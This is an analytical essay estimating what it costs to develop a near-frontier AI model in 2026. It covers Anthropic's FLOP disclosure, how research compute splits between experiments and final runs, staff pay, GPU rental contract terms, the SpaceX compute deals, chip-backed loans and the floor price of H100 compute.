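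### Anthropic's disclosure of December 2026

McCandlish and Kaplan both stated on December 4 that most Claude models of 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP. Many used far less, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). McCandlish also confirmed that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) on the forum LessWrong. The confirmation matters because a lab could keep pretraining small and put most of its compute into the later stages.

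A run just under the limit would have cost up to $165 million at March's contract price, assuming BF16 and 40% utilization. Adding the reinforcement learning from the earlier example would raise the cost to $264 million, while using FP8 instead of BF16 could reduce the original $165 million to under $100 million. Epoch AI's method, with Grok 4's cost per operation, gives about $100 million for the same run. Extending GPT-4's $40 million cost at 2.4 times a year gives about $860 million for autumn 2026. Using that trend to estimate the cost of a typical new Claude model therefore probably gave a figure at least eight times too high.

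Some estimates for individual models have been more accurate. Anthropic told the business professor Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Epoch AI's estimate for that model, 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, corresponds to about 23 million H100-hours, or $46 million at the contract prices of late 2024. Anthropic also said that future models would be much bigger. If Epoch AI's figure is right, most of the 2026 models used at most three times as much compute as Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

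Estimates for the next generation of models held up less well. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the size of unreleased and undocumented models from prices and chip supplies, had guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 series took 3 × 10^26 operations in FP8. Replying to backslashN, Nesov cut the guess from 650 billion active parameters to 450 billion, halved the number of training tokens per parameter from 120 to 60, and switched the format to BF16. By the 6 × N × T rule, the new guess is 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP, about a quarter of the old one. The implied hardware falls only by half, from about 50,000 H100s to 25,000, because each BF16 operation takes twice as long, so the error in dollars can be smaller than the error in FLOP.

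Nesov also points out that "most" allows for exceptions. Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10^26 FLOP, and Opus 5.5 may have too. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP in BF16, a figure Nesov uses for illustration, renting the compute would have cost about $495 million at March's price. The disclosure is therefore stronger evidence about the cost of a near-frontier model than about that of the best one.

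Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's numbers, and the company is using them to argue for a lower regulatory threshold than the 10^26 FLOP that laws in California and New York use to define frontier models. But there is reason to believe the claim, because McCandlish expects a lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most other developers and concedes that publishing the figures hurts the company competitively, according to IT之家. McCandlish also thinks Anthropic trains more efficiently than its rivals, without having seen their data, so it would be rash to apply the same limit to OpenAI, Google or xAI.

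A newcomer with $165 million could not simply train a model equal to a Claude model, because the compute cost is low thanks to methods that Anthropic has mostly kept to itself. Kaplan credits algorithms with most of the recent growth in capability and believes a developer could stay at the frontier without any run exceeding 10^26 FLOP. Even so, Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers also need it for experiments and for generating training data. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure from July to September 2026. A 10^26 FLOP run at November's H100 price would cost about 2% of that.

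## Experiments, staff and other costs of developing a model

Anthropic spends the rest of its compute budget on research, other training runs and serving customers. A newcomer has no customers to serve yet, but it can't go straight to the final training run.

A developer cannot afford to test a new idea on a run of 10^26 FLOP, so it tests the idea on small models and extrapolates. Each experiment is cheap, but a hundred experiments that each cost 1% as much as the final run add up to the cost of that run. Some ideas work on small models and fail on large ones, so the developer tests the promising ones again at larger sizes. It also pays for runs that break down and for finished models it decides not to release.

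Developers also use existing models to write training text, known as synthetic data. Writing a token takes roughly two operations per model parameter, a third as many as training on it, but chips run at much lower utilization when writing. If the model writing the text is the same size as the one being trained, and utilization is 10% for writing and 40% for training, a token costs about a third more to write than to train on.

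Reinforcement learning needs environments, which are sets of practice tasks with software that scores each attempt. One task might be a program with a bug, plus tests that pass once the bug is fixed. Engineers or contractors must build these tasks and check that a model can't score well by cheating. Some developers also license data from publishers and other owners. The license fees and most of the labor costs don't depend on GPU prices.

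Coding agents are replacing some research labor with compute. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, OpenAI researchers' use of these agents was recently doubling about every month, measured at the prices OpenAI charges outside developers.

### Final runs as a share of research compute

Companies rarely disclose how they divide their compute. But MiniMax and Z.ai listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, and their listing documents showed what they spent on research compute. Denain and Wu compared these totals with the estimated cost of the companies' final training runs, as Epoch AI had already done for OpenAI.

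A company pays for a model's compute some months before releasing it. Denain and Wu therefore matched each year of spending with the models that came out in the year starting one quarter later. They took each model's FLOP from Epoch AI's database, or set a range where the company had disclosed too little, and converted the FLOP to dollars with the usual formula.

Since nobody outside the companies knows the GPU price or utilization, Denain and Wu ran a simulation of 50,000 draws. For each draw, they picked a price and a utilization at random from their ranges and applied them to all the models. Using the same values for every model widens the error bars, because a wrong guess about utilization then affects every model in the same direction.

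The last two columns of the table follow from the totals and the median shares.

| Company | Spending period | Research compute | Share in final runs | Cost of final runs | Total divided by final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million | 10.4 |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million | 4.4 |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million | 8.1 |

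MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02. Denain and Wu put its cost at $18 million, with a 90% range of $5 million to $51 million, and think it took about 40% of MiniMax's training compute. They find this plausible because Hailuo brought in 32.7% of the company's revenue. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share drops to 12.2%, with a range of 6.4% to 23.5%. This figure is probably too low, because the calculation removes Hailuo's final runs but still counts the research that led to them in the total.

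The totals also have problems. Z.ai's covers only compute bought from other companies, not its own hardware. Epoch AI has also published a spending breakdown based on the same listing documents, and its figures are hard to reconcile with Denain and Wu's. The breakdown gives MiniMax $142 million of research compute for the first nine months of 2025, while Denain and Wu give $141 million for those months plus the previous quarter. For Z.ai, the breakdown gives $183 million for the first half of 2025, which would leave only $33 million of Denain and Wu's total for the previous half-year. If Denain and Wu's totals are too low, the final runs' true shares are even smaller.

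The assumed delay of one quarter has the opposite effect. You estimates that OpenAI's compute spending triples each year, or grows about 32% per quarter. If the research behind a model happens one quarter earlier than Denain and Wu assume, it falls in a period of lower spending, and OpenAI's share for final runs rises from 9.6% to about 12.6%, which is still a small part of the total.

These shares are in dollars, the right unit for a developer drawing up a budget. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the arithmetic operations than of the spending, because chips used for experiments sit idle more often, both between jobs and while researchers fix bugs.

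### What the leading labs spend

OpenAI's accounts are consistent with the $5 billion estimate. *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* reports research and development expenses of $7.81 billion in 2024 and $19.18 billion in 2025, based on leaked audited documents that Zitron saw and the Financial Times verified. If $5 billion of the 2024 total went to research compute, $2.8 billion would be left for staff and everything else. Of the 2025 total, $10.59 billion went to Microsoft, which Zitron believes was most likely for training. For 2026, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute for all purposes, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI chip users explorer*.

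Anthropic's spending has risen even faster. Compute and infrastructure cost it $433 million in 2023, by You's account, and $7.33 billion in 2025, according to *We must pay Google the difference* (Dina, 2026). These costs were $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (EconoTimes, 2026), and $9.863 billion in the third quarter alone, according to the research firm Sacra. Anthropic blamed that quarter's thinner margin mainly on $5 billion of expensive short-term compute, so even a leading lab can pay extra when it needs chips quickly.

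These totals include the cost of serving customers. Epoch AI used press reports to estimate that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.7 billion on serving customers in 2025. The sum is about 7% below the figure Anthropic later reported, so the split is probably roughly right for that year, but it may have changed a lot since.

A rough calculation suggests that final runs account for a minority of compute spending at Anthropic too. Ten runs of 10^26 FLOP at $165 million each would cost $1.65 billion, or 9% of the $18.8 billion that Anthropic spent on compute in the first nine months of 2026. If only half of that $18.8 billion went to research, the ten runs would make up 18% of research compute spending. The choice of ten runs is arbitrary, and one or two much larger models could raise the share considerably.

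### Staff

Cottier and colleagues estimated the full development cost of four older models: GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. Research staff accounted for 29–49% of the cost, hardware for 47–64% and energy for 2–6%. Excluding shares and options from staff pay lowered the staff portion to 19–33%.

The staff cost estimates are based on the number of contributors named in each model's paper and an assumption about how much of their time each spent on it. For all the models except Gemini Ultra, the assumption was 5% to 80% of a full-time job, with a median of 20%. The estimated cost of a full-time researcher was $210,000 to $690,000 a year, with a median of $330,000. These ranges are wide, so the estimates of staff's share of development costs are rough.

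The shares also assume that the developer owns its chips. Renting costs about twice as much by the paper's comparison, which makes staff a smaller part of the total. If staff take 40% of an owner's budget, doubling the other 60% lowers their share to 25%. The two Chinese companies spend close to that share on staff.

| Expense | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January to September 2025 | Z.ai, January to June 2025 |
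|---|---|---|---|
| Research compute | $4.1 billion (42%) | $142 million (45%) | $183 million (59%) |
| Compute for customers | $2.7 billion (28%) | $38 million (12%) | $9 million (3%) |
| Staff | $2.9 billion (30%), including other costs | $48 million (15%) | $72 million (23%) |
| Other | – | $86 million (27%) | $48 million (15%) |

Staff made up 25% of combined spending on staff and research compute at MiniMax and 28% at Z.ai. These figures cover all employees, so the share for researchers alone was lower.

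Pay at leading developers has risen steeply since Cottier and colleagues made their estimates. Anthropic's employees cost it $1.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $106,920 per person per month (Kabir 2026, *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*). That average, which covers all staff, is almost $1.3 million a year, about four times the older median for a researcher. Much of it is presumably stock. A new developer can offer stock too, but it will be less attractive to recruits who could have Anthropic's. Spending on compute has grown even faster than pay, and Anthropic's staff bill that quarter was about a sixth of its compute bill.

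### How much research a follower can skip

Leading developers have to find out which ideas work at scale, and most ideas don't. A follower can read their publications, hear rumors, and study or distill their models. Sometimes just knowing that something is possible helps. Denain and Wu reason that a follower should therefore need fewer experiments and put a larger share of its research compute into final runs.

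MiniMax's 22.6% fits this prediction, but Z.ai's 12.3% is close to OpenAI's share. Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive because they have only three companies, with wide error bars on each. Without the video model Hailuo, MiniMax's share is similar to the other two, so most of the support for the prediction comes from a single model whose cost is uncertain by a factor of ten.

The final run's share of the budget is also a weak test of the argument, because a follower can skip most of the leader's experiments and still have the same share. Suppose a follower needs only a tenth of the leader's experiments and, because of what it has learned, can also train a good model with a tenth of the compute. Its final run then takes the same share of its budget as the leader's does.

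The dollar amounts may be more informative. Outside its final runs, OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion on research compute in 2024, while Z.ai spent about $190 million in the year its figures cover. Followers clearly can train large models without research budgets like OpenAI's, but it is less clear how much of the difference comes from copying what works and how much from settling for weaker models. Separating the two would require comparing companies with equally good models, and the listing documents cover too few companies for that.

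### What this does to a newcomer's budget

The three companies spent about four to ten times as much on research compute as on their final training runs. Cottier and colleagues assumed a lower multiplier of 1.2 to 4, based on GPT-3, OPT-175B, BLOOM and Meta's computing infrastructure. Their range covers the work on a single model, while the higher one covers all of a company's research in a year, including ideas for later models. Their range also comes from a time when training involved less reinforcement learning and synthetic data. For a newcomer today, a multiplier of four seems a reasonable guess if the company mostly follows known methods, and ten if it has to work out many methods itself.

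The table shows the compute cost at $2.35 per H100-hour, again assuming BF16 and 40% utilization.

| Size of final run | Final run alone | × 1.2 | × 4 | × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP (Kimi K2.5) | $10 million | $11 million | $38 million | $96 million |
| 10^25 FLOP | $17 million | $20 million | $66 million | $165 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | $165 million | $198 million | $660 million | $1.65 billion |

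A newcomer that has raised $165 million can pay for a final training run of 10^26 FLOP only if it gets everything right the first time. If developing a model costs four times as much as its final run, the same money covers a model trained with 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. If it costs ten times as much, the money covers one trained with 10^25 FLOP.

Developers must also pay staff. MiniMax's payroll works out at about $64 million a year and Z.ai's at $144 million. For $64 million, a newcomer could hire about 190 people at the older median pay of $330,000, but only 50 at Anthropic's current average pay.

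The multiplier also increases what a newcomer saves when GPU prices fall, because experiments get cheaper along with the final run. If the price dropped from $2.35 to $1.70 an hour, a 10^26 run would cost $46 million less, and with a multiplier of four, total compute costs would fall by $183 million. Including a payroll of $64 million, the project's budget would fall by 25%, from $724 million to $541 million. For a project built around a 10^25 run, the same payroll is about half the budget, so the total would fall by only 14%, from $130 million to $112 million.

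## Cluster size, contract length and credit

These budgets cover only the GPU-hours a developer uses. In practice, the developer has to rent the whole cluster at once, usually for longer than the run lasts, and convince the owner that it will keep paying.

A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million H100-hours in BF16 at 40% utilization. To finish in 90 days, the developer needs about 32,500 H100s at the same time. If it can get them only on a one-year contract at $2.35 an hour, it commits to 285 million GPU-hours, or about $670 million, and the run uses $165 million worth. In general, if the contract is at least as long as the run,

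minimum commitment = cost of the hours used × contract length / run length

The table applies this to a 90-day run. It uses $2.35 throughout, although short contracts normally cost more per hour and long ones less.

| Contract | 10^25 FLOP (3,250 H100s) | 10^26 FLOP (32,500 H100s) |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | $17 million | $165 million |
| 180 days | $33 million | $330 million |
| One year | $67 million | $669 million |
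| Three years | $201 million | $2.0 billion |

A slower run needs a smaller commitment. On 8,000 H100s, the 10^26 run would fill the whole year. But a near-frontier model can be only about a year behind, and rivals keep releasing better models during the run, so training alone would use up the entire allowed lag. A 180-day run on 16,250 chips is a more realistic compromise, with a commitment of about $335 million.

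### What the spare months are worth

A 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP leaves the developer with 215 million other GPU-hours on its one-year contract, for which it owes $504 million. Experiments can use nearly all of them. If developing a model, including the final run, takes four times as much compute as the final run alone, the experiments need about 211 million GPU-hours. The $669 million commitment and the $660 million compute budget from the previous section then cover mostly the same spending, so adding them would double-count it. But the experiments have to come before the final run, so the developer must sign for the full cluster before it knows whether its methods work.

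A follower that copies known methods is worse off because, with a multiplier of 1.2, it needs only 14 million GPU-hours for experiments and has a surplus of about 200 million. Long contracts therefore hurt developers with the leanest plans most, and these are the same developers that a lower hourly price would otherwise help most.

The developer can try to rent out the spare hours. The table shows what it recovers if it uses none of them itself.

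| Spare hours rented out | Recovered, 10^26 | Net cost, 10^26 | Net cost, 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $669 million | $67 million |
| Half, at $1.70 | $182 million | $487 million | $49 million |
| All, at $1.70 | $365 million | $304 million | $30 million |
| All, at $2.35 | $504 million | $165 million | $17 million |

Reselling spare compute works badly when many developers need to do it at once, as in 2024. It worked well in the shortage of early 2026, when SemiAnalysis heard of renters dividing up their clusters and subletting the pieces. A developer that signed at $1.70 in October 2025 would have owed $484 million for the year. If it had managed to relet every spare hour at the March price of $2.35, it would have received $504 million, more than the price of the whole contract, including the hours it used for training. A one-year contract is partly a bet on rental prices, and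 a small company can't afford to lose that bet.

The other use for the spare months is serving customers. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic took in $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and spent $5.6 billion on compute. That is a little over two dollars of revenue per dollar of compute, even counting the compute used for research. But a newcomer would have to find enough customers to fill 32,500 chips within weeks of its first release. MiniMax, which already had products on the market, spent $38 million on compute for customers in the first nine months of 2025. That much compute would fill about three-quarters of the spare hours on a 10^25 cluster, but under a tenth of those on a 10^26 cluster.

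### Who buys which contracts

A 90-day contract would solve the problem, and such contracts exist. SemiAnalysis places everything shorter than three months in a short-term segment, together with on-demand and spot rentals (spot capacity is cheaper, but the provider can take it back). Much of this segment is capacity left over from longer contracts, so a customer can find a few servers for fine-tuning but is unlikely to find thousands of connected chips.

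The middle segment covers contracts from three months to a little over three years. Smaller labs and companies that build products on AI mostly buy for one to three years. The large labs also buy in this segment when their own clusters are late or full, so a newcomer may be bidding against Anthropic for a one-year contract. Most large neoclouds want contracts of at least a year and prefer two or three.

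AI labs sign most of the four- to five-year contracts. They rent clusters that draw 50 or 100 megawatts, enough for roughly 24,000 or 48,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, and they often help design the storage and networking. Even at a hypothetical $3 per chip-hour, renting 24,000 chips for five years would cost about $3.2 billion. One such customer replaces dozens of small ones for the neocloud, which can also borrow against a contract that long.

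How much of this a seller can insist on depends on the market. Neoclouds had little leverage while they had idle chips to fill, but by the spring of 2026 they could demand larger prepayments and longer terms, and choose start dates that suited their own inventory. Small labs were agreeing to contracts of more than four years with over 20% paid up front, which SemiAnalysis calls previously unusual for that length. (Cheah's startups had often paid half in advance in the 2023 shortage, so "unusual" presumably refers to the years in between.)

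On the one-year contract for a 10^26 run, a 20% prepayment is $134 million and a 50% prepayment is $335 million. SemiAnalysis assumes 25% in its price history, which would be $167 million. That happens to be about the cost of the hours the run itself uses, so a developer that had raised just enough for the run would spend all of it on the prepayment and still owe $500 million.

Some buyers can offer another company's promise to pay instead of cash. A hyperscaler (one of the largest cloud companies) sometimes signs the contract with the neocloud and resells the compute to an AI lab. The neocloud can then borrow cheaply because its customer has excellent credit, and the hyperscaler keeps part of the revenue.

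### The SpaceX agreements

SpaceX, the parent company of the AI developer xAI, has disclosed enough about its rentals to show what the largest buyers pay. Quartz reported that in May 2026 Anthropic took over the full capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center in Memphis, which has over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs. By June, Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX covered about 325,000 GPUs at two sites, for $1.25 billion a month through May 2029. Google agreed to pay $920 million a month for about 110,000 GPUs from October 2026 through June 2029, according to the filing quoted in *SpaceX*, by Robonomics. Dividing each monthly payment by the number of GPUs and by 730 hours gives the implied price per GPU-hour.

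| Agreement | Monthly payment | GPUs | Implied price per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, with the May chip count | $1.25 billion | 220,000 | $7.78 |
| Anthropic, with the June chip count | $1.25 billion | 325,000 | $5.27 |
| Google | $920 million | 110,000 | $11.46 |

The June count is the better one for Anthropic because it comes from the same prospectus as the payment, but $5.27 is an average over very different chips. Colossus 1 contains H100s, H200s and GB200s (a Blackwell product that combines GPUs with a central processor), according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*. Robonomics guesses that Anthropic rents 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and about 125,000 Blackwell chips. If that is right and the older chips cost $2.35 an hour, the Blackwells cost about $9.90. If the older chips cost $4, the Blackwells cost about $7.30. The payment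 also covers processors, storage and networking, so none of these figures is the price of the chips alone.

Google's chips are probably mostly GB200s and GB300s. Robonomics found on-demand GB200 prices of roughly $9 to $11 an hour, so $11.46 is expensive for an order of this size. Still, small customers were reportedly paying SpaceX $15 or more for Blackwells before the November cuts. The leaders seem to win by taking a whole data center at once, which most developers could not afford for even a month, rather than by offering the highest hourly rate.

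Anthropic has since enlarged its order. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Anthropic's October prospectus describes agreements worth up to $120.5 billion, with payments of about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity. The newcomer's entire $669 million commitment would cover about a week of those payments. The $3.1 billion can't be converted into an hourly price without a new chip count.

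There is indirect evidence that Anthropic pays a premium for short-term compute. SpaceX's largest customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, paid it about $5.0 billion in the third quarter, the same amount that Anthropic spent on short-term compute. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) points out the match but notes that neither company connects the two sums in its filing. If they are the same money, Anthropic was willing to pay well over its usual rate because each extra chip brought in revenue. A developer without customers has to raise the difference from investors.

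The short length of the agreements is more surprising. Under the June terms, either side could give 90 days' notice after the first three months, so the firm commitment was only about 180 days. The October terms moved the earliest notice dates to January and March 2027. Musk wrote that SpaceX had asked for the short term, and SpaceX told regulators that it could easily find other customers for the chips. So sellers in a shortage don't always want long contracts, especially if they may need the chips themselves. On similar terms, at $2.35 an hour, the newcomer's minimum commitment for a 10^26 run would fall from $669 million to $330 million. But the owner could also take the cluster back, a serious risk for a developer whose run is late.

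Smaller labs can enter this market if they have enough backing. Reflection AI, an American developer of open models, agreed to pay SpaceX $150 million a month for GB300s through 2029, or $6.3 billion in total, according to Robonomics. At Google's hourly price, the monthly payment would rent about 18,000 chips. A 10^26 FLOP training run in 90 days needs about 14,300 chips as fast as the B200, so Reflection has probably rented a large enough cluster for a run of that size.

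### How chip-backed loans work

Sellers care about a customer's credit because they buy most of their chips with borrowed money. A neocloud typically signs up a customer and sets up a separate company to hold the chips and the contract. Lenders then advance part of the purchase price, and the customer's rent repays them. If the rent stops, the lenders can take the chips.

CoreWeave, one of the largest neoclouds, closed a $2.6 billion loan of this kind in August 2026, arranged by JPMorgan and the Japanese bank MUFG. CoreWeave can draw the money in stages as it buys equipment. The loan runs for about five years, but the customer contracts behind it average about three, according to *The Contracts Run Three Years. CoreWeave's Newest Debt Runs Five* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). Unless CoreWeave repays most of the debt in the first three years, the lenders are relying on there still being demand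 for the chips in the last two.

Seizing a cluster is also harder than seizing a building, partly because the engineers who run it can leave. Lenders behind a $5 billion loan to xAI in 2025 have the right to take over Colossus and rent it to other AI companies. McNulty (2026), in *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth*, notes that about 9% of data center GPUs fail each year and that a cluster's value depends on the engineers who know how to keep it running.

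The customer's credit affects the interest rate on a cloud provider's loans. According to Feeley's *Are the Neoclouds Done?* (2026), CoreWeave paid 2.25 percentage points above the benchmark rate in March for an investment-grade loan, but 5.5 points above it in August for a loan backed by customers with weak credit ratings or none. On $35,000 of debt per chip, the difference adds only about 13 cents to the cost of a GPU-hour.

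The amount lenders will advance matters more. Suppose a cluster costs $1 billion. If lenders advance 70%, the owner has to find $300 million, and if they advance only 50%, it has to find $500 million. At 50%, an owner with only $300 million can either build a cluster 40% smaller or ask its customers to prepay the missing $200 million. A customer like Google can skip the prepayment because its signature on the contract is enough for the owner to get the loan, but a startup has to put up cash. If a startup's prepayment on the one-year contract rises from 20% to 40%, it needs an extra $134 million before training starts, even though the hourly price hasn't changed.

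Long contracts also protect the lender from falling rents. A research note summarized in CFi.CN's *Neocloud高杠杆扩张期 靠长协与GPU抵押续命* (2026) estimates that small orders earn neoclouds more per hour but stop being worthwhile if compute prices fall by more than 15%. A neocloud that expects such a fall will therefore be reluctant to buy new chips for small customers, though it may gladly rent them chips it already has.

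### Tighter lending in late 2026

Lenders became more cautious in the autumn. Nvidia had announced a plan to bring more than $500 billion of outside money into AI infrastructure, according to Axios' *Nvidia almighty* (2026). But Reuters' *Nvidia's bet that its chips can finance the AI boom* (2026) reported on October 1 that banks and investors seemed to put a lower value on the chips and the infrastructure around them than Nvidia did. Interest rates were also rising, according to The Information's *Are GPU Loans Safe From Rising Rates?* Nebius took a 364-day loan from Citi while the market for riskier bonds was on hold until after the American midterm elections, according to Second Order by TKN's *Neoclouds Stack* (2026).

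Anthropic added this risk to its amended prospectus, warning that contracted compute may arrive late, cost more or not arrive at all if its suppliers lose their financing. According to Cape Fear Advisors, about $213.8 billion of Anthropic's $895.4 billion of commitments depends on conditions such as a supplier's financing or can still be terminated.

Musk went further on October 25, writing that debt markets had "almost entirely shut off" companies without substantial revenue from businesses other than AI data centers. His view isn't neutral, because SpaceX competes with those companies and had just borrowed $40 billion for GPUs. Feeley agrees with Musk, but also reports that riskier bonds made up about 46% of the roughly $80 billion of data center bonds sold in 2026, up from 24% in 2025. Weak borrowers therefore raised about $37 billion in 2026, so any shutoff must be recent.

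Feeley attributes the caution to chips losing value faster than their owners repay the loans. In Feeley's example, lenders advance $700 million on a $1 billion cluster, and two years later the chips are worth only $430 million. This assumes that resale value follows SemiAnalysis's composite index, which fell 57% by October 2025. One-year contract prices fell 44%, which would leave the chips worth about $560 million. The example also leaves out repayments. An owner that repaid the loan evenly over five years would owe $420 million by then, slightly less than Feeley's value for the chips. H100 rents have risen since, so this collateral looks safer than it did a year ago. The argument is stronger for newer chips bought at 2026 prices with little of the loan repaid so far.

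Guarantees could make up for lenders' caution, but they mostly help borrowers who are already well connected. Nvidia has guaranteed up to $105 billion for an OpenAI campus in Ohio. In return, the campus will use only Nvidia equipment. The guarantee takes effect only once financing, land, power and chip orders are under way, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026).

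If lenders lend less for long, neoclouds will build less, and the chips that get financed will go first to tenants with strong credit. Existing chips won't disappear, however. When the fiber-optic company Global Crossing failed after spending more than $15 billion on its network, a Singaporean state-linked company bought 61.5% of it for $250 million, and the cables kept carrying traffic. An owner that bought a data center at a similar discount could charge low rents and still profit. But Feeley expects the buyers to be hyperscalers, other investment-grade companies and state-backed investors, and some of them will want the chips for their own models.

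## Power, buildings and networking when GPUs are cheap

A company that buys GPUs for almost nothing at a bankruptcy sale still has to pay to power, house, connect and repair them. These costs set a minimum price for a GPU-hour, because no owner will rent out chips at a loss for long.

### What a one-gigawatt data center costs

A typical one-gigawatt AI data center costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run, according to a May 2026 estimate in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Epoch AI spreads the upfront cost over the life of the equipment and buildings, with interest. Each year, this comes to 24% of the purchase price for servers and network equipment, and 13% for buildings, which last longer. Including running costs, the total cost of ownership is $8.5 billion a year, of which servers make up 60%.

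The estimate is for a large American cloud company that fills its own building with Nvidia's GB200 servers. The table breaks down the rest of the cost. Its rows, apart from the totals and the servers' share, are rougher because they are back-calculated from Epoch AI's inputs.

| Part | Up front | Per year | Share of yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers | $21 billion | $5.1 billion | 60% |
| Network | $3 billion | $0.7 billion | 8% |
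| Buildings, cooling and electrical equipment | $14 billion | $1.8 billion | 21% |
| Electricity | – | $0.6 billion | 7% |
| Repairs, staff, taxes and other | – | $0.3 billion | 4% |

The network figure looks about right. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* summarizes Bernstein estimates in which switches, network cards, data processors and copper cables take roughly 9–12% of the budget, or $3–4 billion. The yearly total is less certain because it would be about $13 billion if servers and network equipment lasted three years, and $7 billion if they lasted seven.

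The 40% of the cost that isn't servers covers concrete, transformers, electricity, technicians and the like, and a cheaper chip needs just as much of them. If servers cost half as much, the total would fall by 30%, and these other costs would make up 57% of it. Even free servers would cut the total by only 60%. A glut of chips might also make the rest more expensive, since more owners would be competing for power and space. Chips that do more work per watt do reduce these costs per operation.

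### The floor price of an H100-hour

The floor depends mostly on how much power an H100 needs, including its share of the server and network. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* puts that data center's capacity at 340 megawatts for 276,000 H100-equivalents (a unit that counts a newer chip as several H100s). That is 1.23 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, which is probably a little low for a real H100 because the newer chips do more computation per watt. Dividing by the roughly 220,000 physical GPUs instead gives 1.55 kilowatts, which is probably a little high because the newer chips each draw more power.

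Cooling and electrical losses add 14% in Epoch AI's cost model, which uses an electricity price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour. The low case below uses the model's assumption that the equipment draws 71% of its rated power on average, while the high case assumes it draws full power constantly.

For the building, the low case uses $8 million per megawatt, the bottom of the American range in ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* The high case uses the $14 million per megawatt that Epoch AI estimates for everything except IT hardware. For the network, the low case uses the $3 billion per gigawatt from the table above, and the high case uses about $5,700 per chip, which is what Cottier and colleagues' method implies for an A100. Both cases treat the whole server as free.

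| Cost per H100-hour | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity, including cooling | $0.08 | $0.15 |
| Building and electrical equipment | $0.15 | $0.32 |
| Network | $0.10 | $0.16 |
| Repairs, staff, taxes and other | $0.04 | $0.05 |
| **Total** | **$0.37** | **$0.68** |

The floor is therefore 22–40% of the $1.70 that a one-year contract cost at its low in October 2025. At the floor price, a run of 10^26 FLOP in BF16 at 40% utilization would cost $26 million to $48 million, compared with $119 million at $1.70. An owner also has to cover the hours when nobody rents the chip. If it goes unrented a fifth of the time, the high case rises to a little over $0.80. Small sites probably also pay more for staff, but tripling that cost would add only about ten cents.

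The $1.70 price seems to have been close to the full cost of owning an H100. An earlier version of Epoch AI's model estimated the cost of a 100-megawatt site with H100 servers at $10.8 million per megawatt per year, which is also about $1.70 an hour per chip at 1.4 kilowatts each. A provider would therefore have had little reason to buy new H100s to rent out at that price, though it could afford to keep renting out the ones it had.

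An owner with a half-empty data center might temporarily charge less than the floor price, at little more than the cost of electricity and repairs, about $0.13 to $0.20 an hour. A newcomer might find such prices in a glut, but they would last only until someone else wanted the space and power.

### When owners switch off old chips

If a site has power to spare, an old chip can keep running as long as its rent covers electricity and repairs. If the site has no spare power, the old chip takes up power that a newer one could use better, and the owner may replace it while it is still profitable. Assuming that rent is proportional to the work a chip does, replacement pays if

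p × n × (g − 1) > c

where p is the rent per H100-hour, n is the number of H100s that one megawatt can run, g is how much work the new chips do with that power relative to the old ones, and c is the hourly cost of the new servers.

One megawatt runs about 700 H100s at 1.4 kilowatts each. In Epoch AI's model, new servers for each megawatt cost $5.1 million a year, or about $580 an hour. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* estimates that ten gigawatts could run 3.7 million GB200 GPUs, or 2.7 kilowatts per GPU, compared with about 1.6 for an H100 with cooling. A Blackwell GPU does at least 2.3 times as much 16-bit arithmetic as an H100, so g, the gain in arithmetic per kilowatt, is about 1.4.

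With these numbers, replacing H100s is profitable when they rent for more than about $2.10 an hour. At $1.70, the extra work wouldn't cover the cost of the new servers. At November's $2.95 it would, if the owner could get them at the modeled price. Low rents alone therefore keep old chips in use. Cheaper new servers make replacement worthwhile at lower rents, because halving their price halves the threshold to just over $1. At the original server price, a new chip that did twice as much work per watt as the H100 would lower the threshold to about $0.83.

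The threshold is approximate, since a small error in power per chip changes g − 1 a lot. Owners can also move old chips to a site with spare power, if they can find one, instead of scrapping them.

### Grid connections and electrical equipment

A 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP on 32,500 H100s needs about 52 megawatts including cooling, and one of 10^25 FLOP needs about 5. Five megawatts might fit in a small part of an existing data center, but 50 can require a new substation, which even a developer with enough money may not be able to get quickly. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* reports that utilities are struggling to supply AI projects, that transformers and cooling equipment are in short supply, and that a large data center can take years to build.

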